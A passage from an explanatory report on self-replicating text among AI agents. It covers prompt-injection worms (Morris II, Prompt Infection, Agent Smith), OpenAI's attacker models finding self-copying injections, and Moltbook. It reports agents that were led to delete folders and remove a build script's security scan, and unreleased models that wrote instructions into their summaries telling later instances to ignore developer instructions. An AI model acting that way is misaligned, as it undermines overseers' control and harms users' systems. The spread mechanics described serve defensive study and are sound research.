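The paper's other set-up, the "soup", does contain several texts. At each step the program picked one text to replace, showed it to a randomly chosen model along with one or more of the others, and put the model's response in its place. With five random texts, TinyDolphin and Qwen settled into messages about balanced lifestyles or their willingness to help. The content stayed the same, but successive messages differed by about two characters because each model undid the other's formatting. TinyDolphin always put a space at the front, and Qwen always removed the trailing space and added a line break.

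In a soup of all three models, the starting texts were passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in several languages. TinyDolphin answered in English whatever the language of the prompt, and soon all the texts in the soup were in English. This happened because TinyDolphin kept translating the other models' texts, not because English texts were copied more. In Solé and colleagues' equation, that would count as mutation from one meme to another, not as fitness. After more than 900 messages, the three models had moved from human rights to analysing faulty CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

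The log of that run includes what looks like a real act of copying. TinyDolphin wrote a sentence about an incorrect font-size property into one of the three places in the soup. At the next step Mistral, given that sentence as context, replaced the text in another place with a message that began with the same words. A text can spread if it can take over other places as well as survive rewriting in its own. But this is one event in one run, and the models were tiny even for their time. The largest went about fifteen times as long as the smallest without converging, so these results are a poor guide to current models.

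### Worms that researchers built

In the same year, the security researchers Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) wrote self-copying prompts on purpose. They built an email worm called Morris II, named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested their prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model LLaVA, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

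The worm had two versions, which Nassi describes in a passage quoted in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. One attacked assistants that store incoming mail in a database and look up relevant messages when drafting a reply. When the assistant retrieved the poisoned email, the model wrote a reply that carried private data and could infect the next client, whose assistant stored it. The other version hid the prompt in an image and made the assistant forward the message. Forwarding requires much less of a model, because mail software copies an attached image exactly, whereas a model passing on a written prompt has to write out the important parts again, with a chance of error each time.

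In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) moved from email to groups of agents that work together and read one another's output. They injected a prompt with instructions to do something harmful and to include the prompt in whatever the agent passed on. It spread even when the agents did not share all their messages. A more capable model was not necessarily safer in these tests, because once it started following the prompt, it carried out the instructions more reliably, including the instruction to copy.

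The largest of these experiments, *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024), simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA, chatting in random pairs. In each pair, one agent picked an image from its memory and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The researchers had adjusted one image by computer so that agents carrying it would tend to pick it and give harmful answers. They gave it to a single agent, and it spread to almost all of them.

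The growth follows an equation from the study of epidemics. Let *s* be the share of agents that carry the image. In each round half the agents ask and half answer, so a carrier puts a question to a non-carrier in a number of pairs equal to *s*(1 − *s*)/2 of the population. Let β be the chance that the image takes hold in such a pair, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round, for instance because newer images push it out of memory. Then

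d*s*/d*t* = β*s*(1 − *s*)/2 − γ*s*

where the first term counts new infections and the second recoveries. A carrier infects β/2 others per round while the image is rare and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so *R* is β/(2γ). If β is no more than twice γ, the image dies out. Otherwise it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. With a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.1, for example, *R* is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up as carriers.

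If the image always takes hold and no agent ever loses it, the number of carriers grows by half in each early round. In a population of a million, the image spreads from one agent to half of them in about 34 rounds, and a population ten times as large would need about six more. These numbers depend on random pairing, which lets the image reach every agent. If agents mostly talked to the same few others, the image would run out of new hosts much sooner.

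Gu and colleagues followed a single image, so nothing in their simulation could evolve, but the equation shows how a better variant would spread. Suppose the image has an *R* of 4 and has settled at three-quarters of the agents, and each agent can carry only one version. If a new version with an *R* of 5 appears, a quarter of the agents are free to catch it. Each of its carriers infects 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 others, so it spreads. Once it has settled at 80% of the agents, each carrier of the old version infects only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others, and the old version disappears. Selection here favours any variant that raises β, which it could do by being more persuasive, or lowers γ, which it could do by staying in memory longer.

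Developers have since trained their models to resist injections, which lowers β. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a technique that worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of "stronger" injections at about 3.8%. An injection with that success rate, if it were copied every time it worked, would still spread if each host showed it to 27 new readers.

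### A search that rewards copying

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections by playing against defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a basic text predictor into a usable product.

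On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to June 27. Researchers had given a GPT-Red-type attacker the extra goal of making the target repeat its injections somewhere that others could read them. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, reports that they ran the attacker in training environments for ordinary office tasks, especially those that use email and calendar connections.

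In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. Text in the email told the assistant to write in Spanish and to quote the whole message in its reply. The assistant did both, so the reply contained the instruction. In another case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then write the attack into a file. Injections also got into code comments. A fake note about the agent's earlier work led it to remove a security scan from a build script. On Slack, a workplace messaging service, a series of messages gradually drew an agent away from its task until it posted for the attacker and repeated the injection.

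CBINEWS reports that a model based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, and that they worked on a target with the same base. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found the Slack attack, which worked on GPT-5.5 itself. Wording found this way may work better on the model that found it than on others. If so, it would spread among agents built on that model and stall elsewhere.

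OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls, where the emails and files existed only in training and evaluation environments. Cross adds that the published examples show a single agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents, so they provide no estimate of *R*. *R* could be low for email because a reply goes back to the sender. An instruction could appear in every email between two people and never reach a third mailbox. It spreads further only if somebody adds a recipient or the assistant copies it into a new conversation. A comment in a shared code repository is more likely to spread, because every agent that later works on the file may read it.

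In response, OpenAI has made self-copying one of the goals that GPT-Red pursues when it attacks models in training. The company expects future models to resist such injections better because they will have encountered them before release. It also runs its experiments with attacker models on its most secure research clusters, according to *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026).

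People chose the goal of this search but not the wording of the texts it found. That makes it better evidence about unplanned evolution than Morris II, because it shows that trial and error can find self-copying texts that work on 2026 models. Trial and error on a real platform would be much less efficient. GPT-Red can learn from an attack that almost works, but on a platform a text that nobody copies leaves no descendants to improve on. A platform also doesn't supply a capable attacker that designs each new attempt to be copied.

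However, evolution could start from existing texts. Many ordinary texts, like the MIT licence, already include instructions to preserve them. A helpdesk may ask customers to leave a reference line in their replies, and a notice at the top of a file may tell programmers not to remove it. An agent that follows such requests is being cooperative, and training it to ignore all of them would make it worse at its job. If agents kept some variants of these lines more often than others, those variants would become more common even without an attacker.

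### Instructions that models leave for themselves

OpenAI also disclosed in September 2026 that some models in training had written injections into their own summaries without being asked to, a finding highlighted by Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise everything so far, and the agent continues from the summary. This is called compaction. According to Хакер's *OpenAI раскрыла еще шесть случаев проблемного поведения своих моделей* (2026), OpenAI found injections in 27 summaries by one unreleased model. In one of them, the model told later instances to ignore the developer's instructions.

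Text in a summary is well placed to persist because the model that reads it no longer has the original conversation and has little else to go on. If compaction happens repeatedly, only what the model carries into each new summary survives, so an instruction that leads the model to include it every time will outlast the surrounding facts. Suppose an ordinary detail has a 70% chance of surviving each compaction and an instruction marked as essential has a 95% chance. After ten rounds, about 3% of the details and 60% of the instructions would remain. Compaction would then be selecting for text that causes its own preservation, even without an attacker or a reward for copying.

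An instruction copies itself only if its presence in one summary causes the model to write it again in the next. Finding similar instructions in 27 summaries doesn't establish this, because a model with a tendency to write them could have produced each one independently. Training can strengthen that tendency. If a summary happens to lead to a higher reward, training changes the weights so that the model is more likely to write similar summaries, even if no text passes from one summary to another. One could test for copying by deleting the instruction from a summary and letting the agent continue. If the instruction came back just as often as when it was left in, its presence in the earlier summary would not be what caused the model to write it.

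## Is text copied faithfully enough between models?

A text can evolve only if its copies inherit whatever made it spread. Language models don't reliably preserve this, because they summarise, polish and rephrase. After a few retellings, the plea or joke that made people share a text may be gone. Anthropologists raised much the same objection to Dawkins's memes long before chatbots existed.

### Triggering and copying

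In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that two cultural items can be very similar and causally linked without the later one inheriting anything from the earlier one. For example, one person's yawn sets off another's, and the two look alike, but the second person did not learn how to yawn from the first. If the first had yawned with one eye shut, the second would probably have yawned in the ordinary way. Inheritance requires the information that makes the copy resemble the original to come from the original.

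In an example that Sperber later used with Nicolas Claidière, a lecturer misspells a word and a student taking notes writes it correctly. The student reconstructed the spelling from what they already knew instead of copying it. *The Trouble with Memes* claims that, in general, accurate transmission of cultural information is the exception. People who retell a story remember the gist and fill in the rest from their knowledge of how stories go, so their versions are alike partly because their minds are similar. This undermines the usual evidence for memes, which is that some tales and customs stay the same for generations. That stability doesn't have to come from accurate copying, and assuming that it does takes for granted what needs to be explained.

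The objection is even more serious for language models, because every user of a model gets the same weights, while people's memories differ. If ten different seeds lead to ten new ones that resemble each other, whatever made the best originals better is lost after one generation, and selection has nothing to accumulate.

Psychologists study this process with chains of learners in which each one sees only what the previous one produced. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises mathematical models of such chains, which predict that what survives will drift towards what the learners already expected and depend less and less on the starting material.

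### Telephone games with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh instance of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of text, model and task, 1,800 in all. Software scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

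They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a form towards which different starting texts move when models retell them repeatedly. For each measure, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Chains are expected to end at the same value wherever they began if *s* is 0, and to preserve their initial differences if *s* is 1 and *I* is 0. When *s* is between 0 and 1, feeding the result of one chain into another brings it closer to the attractor, which is at *I*/(1 − *s*) and has a strength of 1 − |*s*|. Suppose *I* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4 for positivity, measured from −1 to 1. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 will be at about −0.02 after one chain, 0.29 after two and 0.42 after three, approaching the attractor at 0.5.

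All 72 combinations of model, task and measure had an attractor by this definition. The attractors were strongest when the model had to continue the text and weakest when it only had to rephrase it. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero. Length depended on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. The effect of one retelling was often a poor predictor of the effect of fifty. In one task, Mistral's first retellings were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

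These scores don't measure how much of a text's content survived, since two texts can be equally long, polite and cheerful without sharing a sentence. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, counted facts instead. They wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 items in it, such as names, sums of money, quotations and expressions of doubt. They then passed it through 100 chains of 100 steps each, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, 8.8 of the 26 items survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

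Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the texts hardly changed. Each item had about a 95% chance of surviving each step at first, and close to a 100% chance later. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges and claims were gone after a single step. A persona that went through such a chain might keep its name but lose the qualifications and quotations that made it distinctive.

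Gemini also moved texts towards a middle level of confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6, and all ten ended near 4.4. If a version had spread because it sounded certain, later copies would have lost that advantage.

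The instruction in these chains was to share "the important parts", which encourages the model to leave things out. Instructions can also encourage faithful copying. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game in which GPT-3.5 was told to pass messages on "as accurately as possible", and warns that such instructions may make texts look more stable than they would otherwise be.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, deliberately gave such orders, telling every model in the chain to pass on the complete message. Each message contained twelve invented facts about a project, and each chain had six steps. DeepSeek-v4-flash retained at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested, and 100% in ordinary prose when also instructed to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, a much smaller model, retained between 61% and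 82%. The average survival rate per step was therefore about 99.5% or better for DeepSeek and 92% to 97% for Qwen.

Capable models can therefore copy accurately if given a reason to. An agent that reads a forum post usually has no instructions on how to retell it, so its copies may be closer to those in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study than to those in Zeng's.

### Descent or common cause

Two agents can produce identical texts without either copying the other. If both announce that memory is sacred, one may have read the other's post. They may also run on the same model, which tends to say this when it describes itself, or on different models whose training data included the same essays. Counting how often the phrase appears can't distinguish these cases.

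One way to separate these possibilities is to measure how often the models produce the phrase without seeing it. If 1% of unexposed agents write it and 3% of exposed agents do, exposure accounts for about two-thirds of the uses in the exposed group. The two groups have to be comparable, with the same models and similar instructions. Otherwise, agents that were already likely to write the phrase may have chosen to read posts that contain it.

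Shared arbitrary details are also evidence of copying. Scholars who work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which rely on shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. A misspelt name or a meaningless string of symbols can be the same kind of evidence among agents. Talk of spirals and recursion is much weaker evidence, since the models of 2025 seem to have been prone to it anyway.

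But exposure to a phrase can make agents use it more often just by triggering it, as one yawn triggers another. The best test is to change a detail and see whether agents pass the change on. One could show some agents a post about spirals and others the same post with "lattices" in place of "spirals". If the second group starts to write about lattices, the word came from the post. If both groups write about spirals, the post only triggered something that was already in the model.

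Zeng ran a test of this kind to find out what happens to errors. After three steps with the small Qwen model, he replaced one person's name with a name that appeared nowhere else in the message. He then continued each chain in two branches, one with the false name and one without. Three steps later, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the true name remained in 86% to 100% of the unaltered branches. Qwen had no built-in tendency to produce the false name, so this is inheritance in Sperber's sense. It is also heritable variation, because the false name was passed on about as reliably as the true one. But a name is an easy case, because nothing in a model's training makes one surname more likely than another in an invented project, whereas an unusual opinion might drift back to the ordinary one.

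Text can descend through shared training data, as when later models learn a phrase that agents have spread across the web. Two agents that learned the phrase this way would be related, even though neither copied the other.

### How long can a text be before errors destroy it?

Selection can work even when copying is imperfect. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how accurate copying has to be for molecules that reproduce with errors, and the same calculation applies to text. Let *q* be the copy fidelity, here the chance that a sentence is copied unchanged. If errors in different sentences are independent, a text of *n* sentences is copied intact with probability *q*ⁿ. Let σ be the text's copying advantage, meaning that hosts copy the intact text σ times as often as damaged versions.

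For every copy that a damaged version leaves, the intact text leaves σ copies, of which σ*q*ⁿ are themselves intact. If that number is below 1, the damaged versions crowd out the original, however popular it is. The intact text persists only if σ*q*ⁿ is greater than 1, which means that

*n* < ln σ / (−ln *q*)

This limit is Eigen's error threshold. With σ = 2, it is just under 69 sentences when *q* = 0.99 and between six and seven when *q* = 0.9. At the lower *q*, a text of seven sentences would be lost even though hosts copy it twice as often as anything else. The table gives the longest text that can persist, in whole sentences.

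| Copy fidelity per sentence | Copied 1.1 times as often | Copied twice as often | Copied ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 6 | 21 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 68 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 692 | 2,301 |

Accuracy affects the limit much more than popularity does. Reducing errors from one sentence in a hundred to one in a thousand makes the limit about ten times higher, while raising the advantage from 2 to 10 makes it only a little over three times higher.

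A text below the limit eventually makes up a steady (σ*q*ⁿ − 1)/(σ − 1) of all copies. When σ is 2 and *q* is 0.99, a text of 30 sentences levels off at 48% of copies and one of 60 sentences at 9%. The rest are damaged versions, which intact copies keep producing.

If we treat each of Zeng's facts as a sentence and assume a twofold advantage, DeepSeek could sustain a text of about 150 facts and Qwen one of 8 to 20. The rate of loss in the first 20 steps of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains would allow about 12. Descriptions of chatbot personas are often longer than that, so models that passed one on by retelling it would lose most of it.

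The formula is too pessimistic in treating every change as damage. If an agent rewrites a sentence and the new version persuades readers just as well, the change doesn't matter to selection. A 40-sentence persona description may owe its success to five sentences. The limit then applies only to those five, because the other 35 can change without affecting how often anyone copies the text. A model's copy fidelity also varies. Gemini dropped many items from a long news story but almost none from the short text that remained.

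### Agents that copy word for word

Agents can copy a file, forward a message or quote a post instead of retelling it, and the software then reproduces every character. For these copies *q* is effectively 1 and there is no limit on length. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total 50 kilobytes, which would be far too long for a telephone game, but an agent can duplicate them with one command.

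A text can persist even if some copies are inexact. Let *v* be the share of copies that are word for word, and suppose the rest are retellings, which never preserve a long text intact. Each act of copying then preserves the text with probability *v*, and the text persists if σ*v* is greater than 1. Just over half the copies must be exact if the text has a twofold advantage, and about 91% if its advantage is only 10%. Agents that sometimes paraphrase could therefore keep a text with a large advantage intact at any length, but would lose one with a slight advantage. Instructions to quote a text in full, like those in the self-copying emails that OpenAI's attacker models wrote, raise *v*.

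Evolution needs variation, and exact copying produces none. New versions have to come from agents that edit the text, perhaps to improve it. A population in which most agents copy files exactly and a few revise them would have both inheritance and variation.

File copying also meets Sperber's requirement, because every character of the copy comes from the original. His argument was about how people retell what they hear, not about mechanical copying. Even for people, *Replicate after reading* concludes that the idea of cultural replication is still valid and useful, though it accepts his points as valuable. How far his argument applies to agents depends on how often they rewrite text instead of forwarding it. That can be measured, and it will probably differ between an agent that maintains code and one that chats on a forum.

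### When there are several attractors

Retelling need not prevent selection either. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) answered critics who considered replicator models inappropriate because people reconstruct ideas under the influence of attractors. One of their replies was that strong attractors can themselves produce dynamics like those of replicators. If every idea quickly moves to one of a few stable forms, the population soon consists almost entirely of those forms, which then compete much as genes do.

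Suppose that agents retell a certain kind of story only as a warning or a joke. Each retelling keeps the form of the original 98% of the time and switches to the other form 2% of the time, so the form is heritable even though the wording varies freely. If agents retell both forms equally often, each ends up as half of the total. If they retell warnings 10% more often than jokes, warnings settle at about 82%. Selection has then changed the population considerably, although no agent copied a sentence accurately.

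Attractors improve fidelity because they repair small errors. A student who corrects a lecturer's spelling passes on the right word more reliably than one who copies exactly what the lecturer wrote. But reconstruction can restore only what the host has already learned. It would also "correct" a deliberately unusual spelling, so it stabilises familiar texts and removes new ones.

If there is only one attractor, all texts end up alike and selection can't favour one type over another. The assertiveness scores in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study appear to follow this pattern. The method that Perez and colleagues used can find at most one attractor per measure, because it fits a single straight line, but their plots suggest that there are sometimes more. With both Llama 3 models, the positivity of the texts gathered around two separate values over the 50 steps. Showing that this is inheritance would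 require checking whether chains that reach one value stay there, and whether the starting text affects which value they reach.

### Selection can improve copying

Hosts differ in how accurately they copy text. If accurate hosts become more common, copy fidelity, which this report has so far taken as given, can itself evolve.

In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) set up a grid of 1,024 small neural networks that exchanged messages of 30 binary symbols. At each step a network picked one message from its memory, wrote a new message based on it and sent that to its neighbours. From time to time it promoted a neighbour, usually one whose messages it had often picked. The promoted network then copied itself, with slight changes to its weights, into a nearby place on the grid. Networks whose messages were often picked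 therefore left more offspring.

In three runs where attention to messages decided which networks reproduced, the most common message reached 446, 453 and 496 copies. It reached only 12, 21 and 81 copies when networks promoted neighbours at random, and six when the networks had different random weights and did not evolve. On a grid of identical, unchanging networks, one message reached 153 copies. Messages could therefore spread without evolution if the networks were all alike, but they became far more common when attention decided which networks reproduced. In a run of 300,000 steps with evolving networks, one message sometimes filled up to 94% of the grid, but new messages kept displacing old ones.

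Guttenberg and Rosa built in a bias towards copying by directly connecting the message a network read to the one it wrote. Without this connection, one message still reached 454 copies, but only four messages exceeded 40 copies, compared with 16 to 43 in the normal runs. They ran most variants only once, and the messages had no meaning. Language models also do not reproduce according to whose messages get attention. The nearest equivalent would be for owners to copy the configuration files of whichever agents attract the most replies, which could favour agents that repeat popular texts accurately.

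Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, directly observed copying improve. Each organism in his experiments was a program that built a tiny language model and trained it to write out the program's own text. Software then ran whatever the model wrote as the next organism. The model's mistakes were mutations, and most of them broke the program. In a separate trial with an extra stretch of text that had no function, one model wrote "evs." instead of "ever", and all 20 of its offspring had the same error.

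Hintze deliberately started one population of 100 organisms from a poor copier. Each organism had a fixed amount of computing power, which was enough at first for 24 offspring. About 5.5% of these, or 1.3 per parent, were exact copies, and for the next three generations no more than 12 of the 100 organisms worked. Then two mutations that helped the model memorise its text spread through the population. One made the model slightly larger and the other made it learn faster. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies.

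Selection preserved only the text that affected reproduction. In another lineage, the program carried a short story by Ambrose Bierce that had no effect on reproduction. After 300 steps, the story had shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title. A third lineage carried 100 facts that also had no effect on reproduction, and 26 of them had mutated by then. If text passed between agents behaves the same way, the parts that get it copied will stay accurate while the rest decays. A persona's request to be shared could then survive long after its life story was lost.

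Hintze also tried a version in which the program copied the model's weights and mutated them slightly. At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, and it is related to the error threshold. Twelve populations survived because a change in what the models wrote turned the line of code that introduced mutations into a comment, which computers ignore. From then on every copy was perfect, so selection for accuracy had stopped evolution in those populations.

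These organisms had between roughly ten thousand and a million parameters, and they copied a program, not conversation. A mistake is usually fatal in a program but not in a forum post, so selection for accuracy should be weaker among posts. The initial rise in fidelity was also observed in only one population. Still, these results contradict the claim that poor copying rules out evolution from the start. Evolution can begin with a poor copier, provided that it leaves at least one good copy on average.

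### A persona that helped to train its successor

A persona can also persist by changing the weights of the model that reads it. Researchers who had earlier written *The Artificial Self*, a paper on what should count as the same AI, tried this with an "awakened" persona from Reddit. Its prompt described the model as "recursion seeking meaning" and included phrases for recovering the persona if it faded.

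The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 224 conversations they had designed, until it readily took on the persona. In the second stage, which was the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interviewed the persona about what a successor should preserve. Claude used the answers to write a specification with seven types of user, ten topics, ten behaviours, 16 vocabulary items and eight things to avoid. It then played the users in 50 new conversations while the persona replied. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone.

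To see whether the weights had changed, the researchers asked each model to rate seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to +2. They measured preference as the rating of the awakened description minus the average rating of the other six. Without the persona's prompt, ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the first fine-tuned model +0.88 and the successor +1.38. So the 50 conversations that the persona had specified worked at least as well as the researchers' 224, although each score rests on only four trials.

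In a second test, the original persona had to pick its own answer from a pair for each of 50 questions. When the other answer came from the successor with the persona's prompt, the original picked correctly 58% of the time (*p* = 0.32). That is not clearly better than guessing, but with only 50 questions the true rate could be from about 44% to 72%. When the successor answered without the prompt, the original picked correctly 98% of the time. The training had therefore transferred a preference for the persona but not its manner of speaking, which still depended on the prompt.

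An untrained GPT-4o with the same prompt imitated the original even better. The original mistook the untrained model's answers for its own 78% of the time. In this test, copying the prompt was enough, and the 50 conversations added nothing that the original could detect. But the original was easily misled as a judge. Under an earlier version of its instructions, it preferred exaggerated imitations of itself, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to warn against that.

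They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model from a different company, on the same 50 conversations. Without the prompt, fine-tuning raised its preference score from +0.25 to +0.42, a much smaller change than in GPT-4o. The conversations contained GPT-4o's replies, which may have suited Llama less well. With the prompt, the original could not tell Llama's answers from its own and was right 52% of the time.

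The researchers described the experiment in an informal online post. It involved one persona and a capable helper that conducted the interview, wrote the specification and played the users. The researchers provided access to the training tools, started every stage and stopped after one successor. A long chain, in which each successor specified the training of the next, would show whether the persona stays the same or drifts towards something GPT-4o and Claude would have written anyway.

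## What spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents?

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities called "submolts", but its rules allow only AI agents to post and people only to read. Within days of its opening in late January 2026, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, predicting the end of humanity, inventing a secret language and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

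If these ideas passed from agent to agent, Moltbook would be a large natural example of text patterns spreading without people passing them on. But people could have told their agents what to post. Agents with similar models and instructions could also have written similar things without copying each other.

Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, which stays active in the background on its owner's computer. OpenClaw agents learn new abilities from "skills", text files that explain how to do something, and Moltbook is one of them. An agent registers itself, and its owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The owner can still decide what the agent says. According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an OpenClaw agent told to publish an exact text will do so immediately.

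### The file that makes agents post

OpenClaw has a scheduler called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the Moltbook skill tells the agent to add an item to its own checklist: if half an hour has passed since the last visit, download the latest instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. Those instructions tell the agent to read the feed and consider commenting or posting.

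This checklist item is a text that causes its own copying, since each agent writes it into a file as the skill instructs. It also lasts, because the agent rereads the file at every heartbeat. But every copy comes from Moltbook rather than from another agent. An agent that follows the item doesn't spread it to more agents than one that ignores it, so there is no selection among the copies. When Moltbook's staff rewrite the instructions, every agent gets the new version at its next download.

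Zerhoudi and colleagues used these rewrites as natural experiments. They collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, along with 41 archived copies of the instruction files, and found six changes. On February 8, new limits for agents in their first 24 hours reduced the average number of first-day actions from 32.9 to 4.0. Around March 1, a new version added an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. General advice had much less effect. The files had long included advice to vote for good posts, but agents rarely voted for comments. They did so slightly more often once voting became a step in the routine.

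These comparisons have no control group, and only four days of data follow the March change. Still, they show that thousands of agents can take up a habit within days without copying one another. Calling their owners "my human" is probably one such habit. The phrase appeared in about 9% of early messages, and the skill file included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with.

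Other features didn't change with the instructions. Throughout the 40 days, agents described themselves in much the same way, flattered each other and used similar vocabulary in every community. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these features to the models. That is plausible for the flattery, which is common in chatbots, but a phrase that agents had picked up from one another would also persist after the instructions changed.

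### Identical messages and shared subjects

Many messages on Moltbook were exact copies of others. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Of these messages, 34.1% were exact duplicates. Among the rest, only 0.2% of sampled pairs shared more than half their words. Holtz concludes that agents repeated templates verbatim rather than adapting them. If so, selection could have made some templates more common than others, but agents produced few new variants that could improve on them.

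The most common message appeared 2,623 times, and another, advertising a cryptocurrency, appeared 2,050 times. Holtz says that seven templates account for 16.1% of all messages, but the counts he lists for them add up to about 7.5%. These counts don't measure how many agents picked up a message from someone else, because one owner can post the same text from many accounts.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days, during which the site had 27,269 agents. One message, a command to create cryptocurrency tokens, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Zhang and colleagues found that 13.7% of the agents had similar names, were active at the same times or posted duplicate content, which they interpret as signs of shared ownership.

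Shared subjects are even weaker evidence of copying. Holtz found language about identity in 68.1% of unique messages, but the agents had reasons to write about identity before reading any posts. All of them ran on language models, most had a file describing who they were, and the site suggested that they discuss life as an AI agent. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which sorted early posts into topics, found several clusters of religious language and left open whether prompts or coordination among the agents had produced them.

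Several studies emphasise how little the agents conversed. Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and Holtz found 19.7% in the smaller network of the first days. The lack of two-way interaction is a good reason to doubt that Moltbook was a society, but it is little evidence about whether texts spread there, because a text spreads by reaching agents that don't yet have it, and a reply only returns it to an agent that does.

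Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates to label how comments relate to posts. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and a rephrasing of the earlier message in only 1.3%. Agents therefore seldom retold a post in the comments, though they may have retold it in new posts.

The vote scores in Zhang and colleagues' data were probably inflated, so they don't reliably show which texts agents preferred. In that data, posts containing attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, had on average six times the score of other posts. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 votes, about 27 for every agent in the sample, while no post has more than 7,858 upvotes in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, which cover a longer period. Zhang and colleagues also describe a post that exposed a flaw in the voting system and included code for sending 50 votes at once.

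Three of the four top-scoring posts also came from among the four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments, a flood that Li (2026) identified in *The Moltbook Illusion*. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, and nearly all the accounts' dated comments came from a single day, February 5. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, which would mean that about a third of the comments on the site reflect one person's choices.

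### How many people were behind the agents?

Moltbook went offline on January 31, after researchers at the security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read the site's database. Wiz found that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, or about 88 each. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post under any agent's name.

Zerhoudi and colleagues got a very different result from Wiz. Of the 106,916 X accounts they found linked to agent profiles, all but eight controlled exactly one agent, so they conclude that there were no bot farms. But an owner can open several X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had neither a biography nor a profile picture of their own. Some of these may belong to people who rarely use X, and others may exist only to register agents. The two counts also cover different groups, because Wiz counted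 every registered agent, including the many that never posted.

How copies should be counted depends on how many owners are behind them. If one person gives 88 agents the same instructions and they all post the same slogan, that should count as one success, with the owner, rather than 88.

### Telling prompted posts from autonomous ones

Li tried to identify human involvement from when agents posted. In the site's first days, its instructions told agents to check in every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make those intervals less regular.

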